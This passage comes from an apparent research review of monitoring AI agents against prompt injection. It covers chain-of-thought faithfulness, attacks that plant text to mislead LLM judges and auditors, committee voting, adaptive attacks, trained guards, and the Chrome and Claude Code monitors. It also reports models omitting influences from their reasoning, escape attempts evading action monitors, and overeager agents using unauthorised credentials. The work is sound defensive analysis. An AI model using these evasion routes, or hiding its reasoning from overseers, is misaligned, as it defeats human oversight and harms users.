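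*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation. The type of hint mattered more. The models acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

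Omissions were common across the studies, but these percentages depend heavily on the measurement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

Models leave out far more from their final answers than from their reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models mentioned the hint in their reasoning but not in their answer in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where it influenced them, and in neither in 11.8%. A monitor that doesn't receive the reasoning, as in some products, misses the mentions that appear only there. However, the study counted keywords, so its count may have included cases where a model mentioned the hint without admitting that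 it relied on it.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that such results don't make reasoning useless for monitoring. METR, which evaluates AI models, points out that a monitor doesn't need a complete account of the model's thinking, and sees reasoning as more like a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning. If so, an agent that has to find a secret, choose a recipient and send a message over several steps is more likely to write down its plan than a model that picks option B because of a hint. Changing a password takes a single call and little planning, so the silence in that case is less surprising.

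### Reasoning or actions?

The main argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that it can reveal intent. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may be fragile. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs for catching a model that cheated on coding tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the same advantage in almost every setting across 13 evaluations, and finds that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026)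 also reports this advantage in small models that run the same layers repeatedly.

Many of these tests examine why a model behaved as it did, such as whether a hint swayed its answer, and its actions alone may not show that. But a hijacked agent usually has to do something visible, such as transferring money or emailing a stranger, and it cannot hide that tool call by leaving it out of its reasoning. When GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the tool calls agents made, they scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the scale in the first table, higher than any monitor that read the reasoning. The judge still has to be capable, since GPT-4o often could not tell planted calls from requested ones.

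Software that holds a tool call until a check returns its verdict can still block the call, so the objection from Jia, Liu and colleagues that a check at this point comes too late to intervene doesn't apply to it. But an earlier warning leaves time to correct the agent's course, and it might also help when the harm is in the answer itself, as in Barracuda's invoice example.

The near-perfect scores for judging actions also come from AgentDojo, where the injections are often obvious. But a payment to a supplier's new account looks the same whether the supplier or an attacker provided the account number. The agent's reasoning may show where the number came from, which a monitor given only the call cannot tell.

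Reasoning may become less informative as models improve. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on their findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. Many hijacks need much less thought than that. Monitoring actions also became less effective. In the institute's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that read only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

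In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI also expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. Training might counteract this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carries information about their own output, without training them against any particular monitor. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning became more useful in all three.

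## Can the auditor itself be injected, and what is the evidence?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacker planted text meant only for the agent, instructing it to send a security code or change a password. Any effect on an auditor was accidental. An attacker who expects a second model to read the trace can write text aimed at both models.

### How planted text reaches the verdict

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, define a language-model judge as a function:

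*R = P(X, C)*

Here *X* is the material to judge, *C* is the context (instructions, criteria and worked examples), *P* is the model and *R* is its verdict. For AlignmentCheck, *X* is the trace, *C* contains Meta's instructions and examples, and *R* is "true" or "false".

The formula has two inputs, but the model receives both as one sequence of tokens, and the boundary between them is no better enforced than the agent's. An attacker who can put text into the trace therefore controls part of the model's input. To get past the auditor, the attacker needs text that causes the agent to take a harmful action and the judge to return "false".

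In Alice's case, planted text can reach the judge by three routes. The email enters the trace as a tool result when the assistant opens it. If the assistant then quotes or paraphrases the email in its reasoning, the attacker's words appear again as the assistant's own. They can also appear in the arguments of a tool call, such as a web address, the body of a message or the stated reason for a payment. Warning the judge to distrust tool results covers only the first route.

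Injected text can change a judge's verdict without giving it an order. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, separates attacks that contain a command from attacks that shift the verdict by changing the content or context of what the judge reads. A filter that searches for the wording of commands will miss an attack that works only through content. For example, an invoice with a supplier's new account number contains no instructions for the judge, but it provides a reason for the payment. The judge may then follow its own prompt perfectly and still approve a transfer to the attacker.

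A single wrong "false" is enough to let a harmful call through. Later checks may come too late, and their input also contains the planted text. An attacker could also try to cause a wrong "true", which would stop the agent's work and waste reviewers' time.

### Can the agent and the auditor fail together?

An attack on an audited agent does harm only if it hijacks the agent and the auditor misses it. Let *a* be the probability of the hijack, *m* the probability of the miss, and *ρ* the correlation between the two events. The probability that both happen is

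*a·m + ρ√(a(1 − a)·m(1 − m))*

Suppose an attack hijacks the agent 20% of the time and the auditor misses 17% of attacks, as AlignmentCheck did in Meta's test. If the two failures are uncorrelated, 3.4% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 11% do. In the worst case, every attack the auditor misses also hijacks the agent, and the figure is 17%. An auditor's miss rate alone therefore doesn't show how much protection it adds.

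An agent and its auditor are more likely to fail on the same text if they share a base model, because the same training gave them the same weaknesses. Maloyan reports that groups of judges from one model family gained much less from voting than mixed groups did, and attributes this to correlated errors. He describes these experiments as preliminary and gives no figures for them.

*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) examined the related question of whether attacks that had succeeded against one judge would work on another. Against small open models, the simplest attack succeeded 62.6% of the time when it came from another open model and 45.3% when it came from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus, so similarity between the two judges seemed to help the attacker. Similarity did not help against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, where attacks from the other large model succeeded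 slightly less often (25.2%) than attacks from the open models (28.7%).

An injection that hijacks a model acting as the agent can also fail against the same model acting as the judge. Task Shield, for example, stopped most attacks even when GPT-4o played both roles. The judge was answering a different question, and text that hijacked the agent usually didn't mislead it. But those attacks weren't aimed at the judge, so the result is little evidence of how well the defense would handle attacks that target both roles.

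### Attacks on language-model judges

*Agent-as-a-Proxy* (2026), a study from February 2026, reported that planted content could mislead monitors that read an agent's reasoning, AlignmentCheck among them.

Most of the published evidence concerns judges used for other tasks, such as grading essays or choosing the better of two answers. Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works on the security of such judges and reviewed 45 in detail. Eight of the 45 study attacks on a judge, and six of those test attacks through the material the judge reads, a route also open to someone who emails an agent. Maloyan and Namiot wrote one of the six and also tested attacks on the judge's own instructions. The other five are by Raina, Shi, Li, Zhao and Wei, each with colleagues.

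| Study | Judges | Judge's task | Largest reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 | Scoring text | About 70% of attacks succeeded |
| Shi and colleagues | Open models such as Llama 3 8B | Choosing the best answer or tool | 89% to 99% of attacks succeeded |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o, JudgeLM-13B and others | Scoring text, code and reasoning | About 70% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded |
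| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and others | Checking answers to reward a model in training | Judges accepted up to 80% of empty answers |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama Guard, ShieldLM, GPT-4 and others | Flagging unsafe text | ShieldLM's detection fell from 71.9% to 3.5% |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Comparing answers, reviewing code | 73.8% of attacks on Gemma 3 4B succeeded |

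These are the highest figures, not typical ones. In the study by Wei and colleagues, for example, detection fell by only 12% on average. The studies also define success differently, and none of the judges read an agent's trace.

Flagging unsafe text is probably the closest of these jobs to an auditor's, because the judge has to flag material that the attacker wants it to pass. Choosing a tool is also close, since the choice determines what an agent will do next. Grading is less similar, because raising a score by two points may count as a successful attack, whereas an attack on an auditor has to reverse its verdict.

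Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt template alone could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. A result for one prompt may therefore not hold for another, even with the same model, so a developer who rewrites AlignmentCheck's prompt to reduce false alarms would need to repeat the attack tests. Raina and colleagues found that judges were much easier to mislead when they scored a single text than when they compared two, and AlignmentCheck judges one trace at a time.

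The attacker has more access in the remaining two studies. Tong and colleagues corrupted 1% of a judge's training data, which tripled the attacker's score. Ding and colleagues edited the judge's written criteria. The judge's accuracy on harmlessness questions fell by up to 27.9%, but it still did well on the benchmark its developers would use to check it. Independent evaluators rated the edited criteria higher than the originals. The sender of an email cannot edit an auditor's prompt, but a dishonest employee or a compromised software update might. A prompted auditor's trusted base therefore includes the file containing its prompt, and a good benchmark score doesn't prove that nobody has tampered with the prompt.

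### One experiment in detail

Maloyan and Namiot tested four attacks on five judges across four tasks, with 50 prompts for each combination. The attacks ranged in complexity from a plain command to an automated search that revised the text using the judge's responses. An attack succeeded if it changed the judge's score by at least two points or reversed the judge's choice between two answers.

| Judge | Plain command | Automated search |
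|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 42.9% |

The plain command worked at least 29.8% of the time on every judge. The search raised the success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but the last two remained harder to mislead than the open models. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the 27-billion-parameter Gemma was barely harder to mislead than the 4-billion-parameter one.

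Maloyan and Namiot also report how often an attack changed the judge's verdict, not just its score. The automated search changed the verdict 26.3% of the time with GPT-4 and 24.1% with Claude 3 Opus, a little over half the success rates in the table. This measure is more relevant to AlignmentCheck, which returns only "true" or "false".

Success also depended on what the attacker could change. Averaged over all judges and tasks, the search succeeded 53.2% of the time when the attacker could change only the text being judged, which is the relevant case for indirect injection, and 68.5% when the attacker could change the judge's own instructions. Results differed by task too, with 51.8% success on code review and 68.7% on predicting which answer people would prefer. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that subjective questions leave a judge more open to manipulation. Whether an action serves a user's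 request is sometimes clear-cut, as when an agent makes a bank transfer during a weather search, but it can also require interpretation.

All five judges are now small or old. The three open models have between 3 and 27 billion parameters, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus date from 2023 and 2024. The numbers are only approximate. Every judge faced the same number of trials on every task, so the average over judges should equal the average over tasks, but for the automated search the average is 58.6% over judges and 60.5% over tasks. The original margins of error were also too narrow. For the 73.8% result, Maloyan later widened the margin from 4.9 to 6.1 percentage points, which is what the standard formula gives for 200 trials.

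### Committees of judges

If one judge is easy to mislead, a developer might ask several and take a majority vote. Maloyan and Namiot tested this with committees of different models, and Maloyan's thesis repeats the results for the automated search:

| Judges voting | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| 3 | 39.4% |
| 5 | 26.8% |
| 7 | 19.3% |

This was the most effective defence in the study. Three filters on the incoming text, used together, still let 42.1% of attacks through.

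Maloyan compares the committee of seven with Gemma 3 4B alone, against which 73.8% of attacks succeeded. But a developer who can afford seven judges would not choose the weakest one if they used only one. The best single judge was Claude 3 Opus, against which 42.9% of attacks succeeded. The committee of three was hardly better than that, and the difference is within the margin of error. The committee of seven did clearly better, but it needs seven model calls for each verdict. Running them in parallel avoids most of the delay but doesn't reduce the expense.

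The Condorcet jury theorem, the usual mathematical argument for committees, does not explain these results. Under the theorem, if members err independently and each is right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right than a single member and becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But the three open judges were wrong more than half the time under the automated search. Seven independent judges that were each misled 58.6% of the time, the average for the five judges, would reach the wrong majority verdict in about 68% of cases. Even seven independent judges as good as GPT-4 would do so in about 41% of cases.

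Maloyan acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover his committees. He hypothesizes that text fitted to one judge works less well on judges with a different architecture, so the others can outvote the misled one. If he is right, the protection depends on the attacker having prepared for only one judge. An attacker who revised the text against the whole committee would probably succeed more than 19.3% of the time.

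A majority vote may also be the wrong rule for a monitor. A stricter rule would flag a run if any judge objects, so the attacker would have to mislead all seven, but it would also raise more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 2.5% of harmless runs and their errors are independent, a committee of seven would wrongly flag about 16% of them (1 − 0.975⁷). The errors are probably not independent, which would mean fewer false alarms but also less protection.

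### Fixed and adaptive attacks

How well a defence performs in a test depends on who chooses the attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) ran adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against prompt injection and related misuse. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. None of the twelve was a prompted auditor that reads an agent's reasoning, but one of those with a rate above 90% was PromptGuard, the classifier that screens incoming text in LlamaFirewall. A developer therefore cannot count on PromptGuard to remove text that might mislead AlignmentCheck.

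Nasr and colleagues list the LlamaFirewall paper among the evaluations that reuse a fixed set of known attacks. AlignmentCheck's scores therefore measure only how well it detects attacks that nobody had revised to evade it. Such attacks occur in practice, and Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. Such attackers may have run the Barracuda phishing campaign.

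In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (June 2026), He, Wang and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive attacks more systematically. They tested seven defences on AgentDojo with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the agent, and took the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged over the defences, these fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On Llama 3.1 8B, another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points instead of 20.1.

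These two averages come from different sets of cases. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on only 40, because adaptive attacks are expensive. They drew the 40 from all four AgentDojo applications but describe them as a "vulnerable subset", so some of the rise may come from easier targets. The small number also makes the result for any one defence imprecise. The highest attack success rate they report against the defences that had looked strongest is 50%, or 20 of the 40 cases, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

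Another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the gap has little to do with evading defences. With no defence to evade, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 33.3% of the time in the fixed test and 57.5% in the adaptive one. This rise must therefore come from better attacks on the agent, the choice of cases, or both. Running the fixed attacks on the adaptive test's 40 cases would help separate these causes.

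None of the seven defences audits reasoning either. They mark or filter the incoming text, look for signs that it has changed the model's behaviour, or train the agent to resist it. He and colleagues argue that such defences fail because they check whether text resembles an injection, and an attacker can always reword it. They recommend checking whether the next action follows from the user's request, which the attacker cannot rewrite. AlignmentCheck does almost the same check.

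Their results give this approach some support. They trained Qwen3-4B on examples of attacks, with and without written reasoning about whether each action served the user's task. An adaptive attack succeeded in 16 of 40 cases (40%) against the version trained without this reasoning and in 11 of 40 (27.5%) against the version trained with it. Their complete method, which uses many more types of attack in training, reduced the average success rate of six adaptive attacks to 2.9% on one model and 3.8% on the other. But this method changes the agent's own weights through reinforcement learning, and a general model prompted with the same question lacks that training. He and colleagues criticise Task Shield for relying on the model's ordinary tendency to follow instructions, though they did not test it.

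### Training a guard against text aimed at it

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, studied planted text that addresses the monitor directly. WARD is a small guard model (0.8 or 2 billion parameters) that protects agents as they browse the web. At each step it reads the user's instruction, the page's code and a screenshot, then decides whether the page contains an injection. It doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it can run in parallel with the agent.

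Cao and colleagues first trained their guard, WARD, on about 177,000 examples of ordinary pages and attacks. They then added 21,000 more, half of them harmless and half containing text aimed at both the guard and the agent. In a third stage, an automated attacker searched for pages that the guard missed, and the guard learned from them.

The guards were tested on malicious pages from five test sets, with new text aimed at the guard added to the page's code, the screenshot or both, which gave 15 settings. Both versions of WARD detected every attack in all 15 settings. WebAgentGuard-8B, an earlier trained guard, detected 85% of attacks on one test set without the added text, but only 23% when the text was in the code. Versions of WARD without the second and third stages also missed many attacks in some settings, and the larger one detected only 17% in its worst setting.

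The difference between the versions shows that a guard can learn to resist this type of manipulation. It learns to treat text addressed to it as a sign of an attack, so adding such text makes the page easier to detect. A sensible attacker would leave that text out and try to write an injection that doesn't look like one. Cao and colleagues also tested this approach, using an automated attacker. It got past the final guard on about 3% to 6% of pages with up to ten attempts at each, and the rate was close to zero with five.

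This attacker had also helped to train WARD, although the pages were new. A more independent test used PIArena, an attack framework developed by another group, on 1,700 text tasks such as question answering and summarising. Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 3% of cases against each version of WARD, and in 92% against PromptArmor, which prompts a general language model to find injections in the text. PromptArmor is closer to AlignmentCheck than any trained guard is, so its failure is a bad sign for prompted auditors. But PromptArmor searches the incoming text for injections, whereas AlignmentCheck compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request.

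WARD was robust without raising many false alarms. It flagged about 0.25% of 7,605 harmless browsing steps, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before.

General models did fairly well at the same job without special training when the attacks were aimed only at the agent. GPT-5.4 detected 92% of the malicious pages in WARD's own test set and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 97%. Their reported precision implies that GPT-5.4 also flagged about 5% of the harmless pages and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 17%. However, the experiment with text aimed at the guard compares WARD only with other trained guards, so it doesn't show whether a strong general model would follow such text, ignore it or recognise it as an attack. A developer could add a few examples of such text to AlignmentCheck's prompt, but WARD needed thousands of training examples to reach its scores.

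### When one text has to mislead two models

An attack written to target both the agent and the auditor may also be less effective against each. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It presents a trained classifier that reads a model's attention maps, which are numbers that show how strongly the model connects each token with the others. The classifier uses the connections between a tool's output and the user's request to sort the output into three classes: text with instructions that conflict with the request, instructions that support it, or no instructions. The class for supporting instructions reduces false alarms on harmless advice, such as a grammar tool's suggestion to use the active voice.

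AlignSentinel doesn't write a verdict in words or follow instructions, so planted text cannot simply tell it what to answer. But the text does affect the attention maps, and an attacker can look for wording that produces harmless-looking ones. Jia, Wang and colleagues ran such an attack on three models, trying to hijack the model and lower the classifier's suspicion at the same time:

| Model | Injections missed, before and after | Attack success, before and after |
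|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 5% | 48% → 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 8% | 41% → 17% |
| Mistral 7B | 0% → 5% | 49% → 19% |

The success rates are for the model without the classifier. As the attacks became slightly harder to detect, their success rate against the model fell by more than half. The classifier misses 5% to 8% of attacks, so at most that share can both evade it and succeed against the model. If the two outcomes were independent, the share would be about 1%.

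The attacker in this test could see the classifier's internal confidence, which the sender of an email normally could not. But the search ran for only 50 steps on each text, and a longer one might find wording that does better on both counts. The tasks were simple text exercises such as spam detection, not tool use by an agent. The classifier wrongly flagged between 3% and 15% of harmless inputs on these tasks, depending on the model.

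The trade-off may be weaker for a prompted auditor. AlignSentinel and the model it protects respond very differently to planted text, so wording that influences one may have little effect on the other. A prompted auditor, like the agent, is a language model that follows written instructions, and the two may even be the same model. The same false explanation could then lead the agent to act and the auditor to approve the action.

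## Does it help to hide untrusted text from the monitor?

A false explanation in an email cannot mislead a monitor that never receives the email. AlignmentCheck reads the whole trace, but a developer can instead build a monitor that receives little more than the user's request and the agent's proposed actions. Google's Chrome browser and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, both use monitors of this kind. The drawback is that such a monitor may also miss facts in the email that determine whether an action is right or wrong.

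### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Chrome's agent clicks, types and moves between websites for the user. A Gemini model, the planner, reads the pages and proposes each action. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) accepts that a malicious page may hijack the planner. A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each proposed action before the browser carries it out. The critic receives metadata about the action but no raw page content, and it mainly checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The design partly follows CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that tracks where an agent's data came from.

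Suppose a user asks an agent to add a T-shirt to a shopping cart, and a product review contains an instruction to open the user's webmail. If the planner follows it, the critic has to compare only "open webmail" with "buy a T-shirt", and it can veto the action. It then sends feedback to the planner, which proposes another action. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

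Parker does not specify what the metadata contains. A web address or text that the planner wants to type into a form could include words from the page, but a critic that never received these details could not check them. He writes that web content cannot poison the critic "directly", which leaves open an indirect route through the proposed action.

Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. Browsers normally stop one origin (roughly, a website) from reading another's data, but an agent that works across the user's logged-in accounts could carry data between them. Chrome's design therefore gives each task two sets of origins. The agent can read pages in both sets, but it can click and type only on pages in the read-writable set. For a user who wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the supermarket's site read-writable. The browser hides embedded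 content that comes from any other origin, so an injection in an unrelated advertisement never reaches the planner.

The planner can propose a new origin, but a variant of the critic first checks whether the origin is relevant to the task. This check doesn't use untrusted web content either. Ordinary code also blocks any web address the model composes unless it is a known public address, because an address can carry private data, as it did in Alice's case.

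Origin sets do little against an injection on a site the task needs. A malicious review on the supermarket's own site is on a permitted origin, so the critic has to catch its effects. Chrome asks the user to confirm some sensitive steps, such as visiting a banking site or making a payment. The first release was simpler than the full design and tracked only the read-writable set.

Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes the critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature and claims it instantly vetoes a hijacked agent's actions. Neither he nor Parker gives a detection or false positive rate, so Chrome's design can't be compared with AlignmentCheck on measured results.

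### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code edits files and runs shell commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user to approve most of these actions, while in auto mode a second model, called the classifier, decides instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier was originally Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general model working from a prompt, much like AlignmentCheck's judge. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists Claude Sonnet 5 as the current default.

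The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except read-only lookups) and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the project. Anthropic removes the tools' results because hostile text comes in through them, and the agent's reasoning because the agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved an action.

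This stops planted text from reaching a judge through tool results or the agent's paraphrase of them, but not through the third route, the arguments of tool calls. Planted text can also still reach the classifier through CLAUDE.md, so anyone who can edit that file is part of the classifier's trusted base.

Anthropic gives the example of a file that instructs the agent to send the project's secret keys to an outside address "for validation". If the agent tries to do this, the classifier can block the request without access to the file, because the user never asked the agent to send secrets to anyone.

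The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it outputs a single token, block or allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. An allowed action runs immediately. If the first stage blocks the action, the classifier gets the same input with a different final instruction and writes out its reasoning before it decides. Most actions clear the first stage, so few of them require written reasoning.

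The second stage can only release actions that the first has held. It therefore reduces false positives but can only increase the number of misses, as Anthropic's results show:

| | Real tool calls wrongly blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data thefts missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second from 52 actions and the third from 1,000 generated cases. An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a credential it happened to find. The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The overeager actions weren't caused by injections, and the synthetic thefts are closer to what a hijacked agent would do.

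In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history.

At a 0.4% false positive rate, a session with 100 independent checks would have about a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. A wrong block usually does little damage because the agent receives the denial and tries another approach. Auto mode returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

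A separate detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before the agent reads them. If a result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning for the agent. This protects the agent, which needs the untrusted text to do its work, while the classifier is protected because it never receives that text.

The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's account to influence the verdict. The classifier had the fewest misses when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

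### The classifier and human approvers

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* supports the decision with a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study was measuring. At one point in each session, the research vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

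The testers rejected the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

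The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the study may underestimate how carefully people review commands that could harm them. But Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, though such a high rate still suggests that many people approve by habit. The study also compares only the detection of dangerous commands, not false alarms.

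Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, perhaps based on the kind of work, so the classifier may not explain the whole difference.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

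### What does zero out of 720 support?

For the same announcement, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against indirect prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. The success rate was 5.83% against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's Auto-review mode, which also uses a model to approve actions. That is 42 out of 720, so each model apparently faced all 720 attempts.

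If the attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario use the same task and planted text, and an agent that resists the text once will probably resist it again. The ten runs therefore provide less information than ten different scenarios would.

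It is safer to count scenarios than attempts. None of the 72 scenarios produced a success in ten runs, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 4.1% of scenarios of this kind would produce any. The success rate per attempt cannot be higher than the share of scenarios that produce a success, so the same 4.1% limit applies to it, however similar the ten runs are.

The true bound may lie between these two figures. If *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, 720 runs are worth roughly as much as

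*720 / (1 + 9ρ)*

independent ones. Jia, Liu and colleagues' *V*, the share of the outcome that was fixed when the agent read the injection, measures the same kind of correlation. It was 0.62 for Qwen3-8B with reasoning. With that value, the 720 runs would be worth about 109 independent ones, and the bound would be 2.7%. The right value for the Claude models is unknown, and a test without a single success can't be used to estimate it. Testing three models doesn't tighten the bound either, because they all faced the same 72 scenarios.

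*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) similarly resamples whole tasks instead of individual tests to calculate margins of error for defences on AgentDojo. It does this because one mistake in a defence's policy for a task can affect every test based on that task.

Both bounds apply only to attacks like those in the sample. These were optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model not included in the reported results. They were new to the tested models, but nobody had adapted them to those models or to the classifier.

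The zero also shows very little about the classifier. With auto mode's checks turned off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts. The agents resisted nearly every attack on their own, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. In contrast, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, and Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of those successes.

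Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that succeeded in three or four of five runs in each configuration (*Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*).

### What an attacker can still control

To measure the classifier separately from the agent's own resistance, researchers have to propose the attacker's action themselves and check whether the classifier allows it. Sharma and colleagues built Ajar to do this for several defences, using AgentDojo's tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct action updates scheduled payment 7 to a new amount. The notice also contains an injected instruction to redirect scheduled payment 6, a Spotify subscription, to the attacker. Both actions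 use the same tool and differ only in their arguments.

Ajar counts an attack as admitted if the defence allows every call that the attack needs. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, auto mode admitted 74 of 581 attacks, or 13%. A list of the tools each task needs, with no restrictions on their arguments, admitted 99 of 609, or 16%. Hiding the notice from the classifier prevents an attacker from using the notice to give the classifier instructions. But the attacker's account number can still appear in the arguments, and the classifier has to judge from the request alone whether the number belongs there.

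Auto mode is permissive, so it interferes little with harmless work. The agent completed 89.0% of harmless tasks with it and 92.4% without it. Sharma and colleagues also tested Permission Assistant, whose classifier likewise judges a call from the user's request without reading tool results. With the same judge model, it admitted only 25 of 609 attacks, but the agent completed 11.3 percentage points fewer tasks. Two judges isolated from untrusted text can therefore differ widely in how they trade security against utility.

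These results do not predict how often real attacks would succeed, because the agent might refuse to propose the harmful call. The test also left out auto mode's injection probe and the earlier tool calls that the classifier would normally receive. AgentDojo's banking and travel tasks are very different from the software work that Anthropic wrote most of the classifier's rules for.

Sharma and colleagues made the agent propose each call by putting an instruction in the system prompt. When they put the same instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. The classifier is supposed to treat the user's messages as evidence of what the user wants, so an instruction there counts in favor of allowing the call. But when a user pastes an untrusted email into the conversation, the classifier receives it as part of the user's message, so isolating the classifier from untrusted text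 no longer helps.

Some harmful actions look like ordinary steps even when the classifier receives all their arguments. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing a malicious software package if the installation looks like a normal part of setting up a project. The command doesn't show what the package will do. The classifier can use earlier tool calls to connect steps that seem harmless separately, but its input leaves out what the agent read between them.

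### The cost of missing context

*ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads while it works. An isolated monitor has the user's request and the proposed action, but not the content the agent has read. If the task is to pay an invoice, for example, the monitor cannot check the payment's amount or account number against the invoice.

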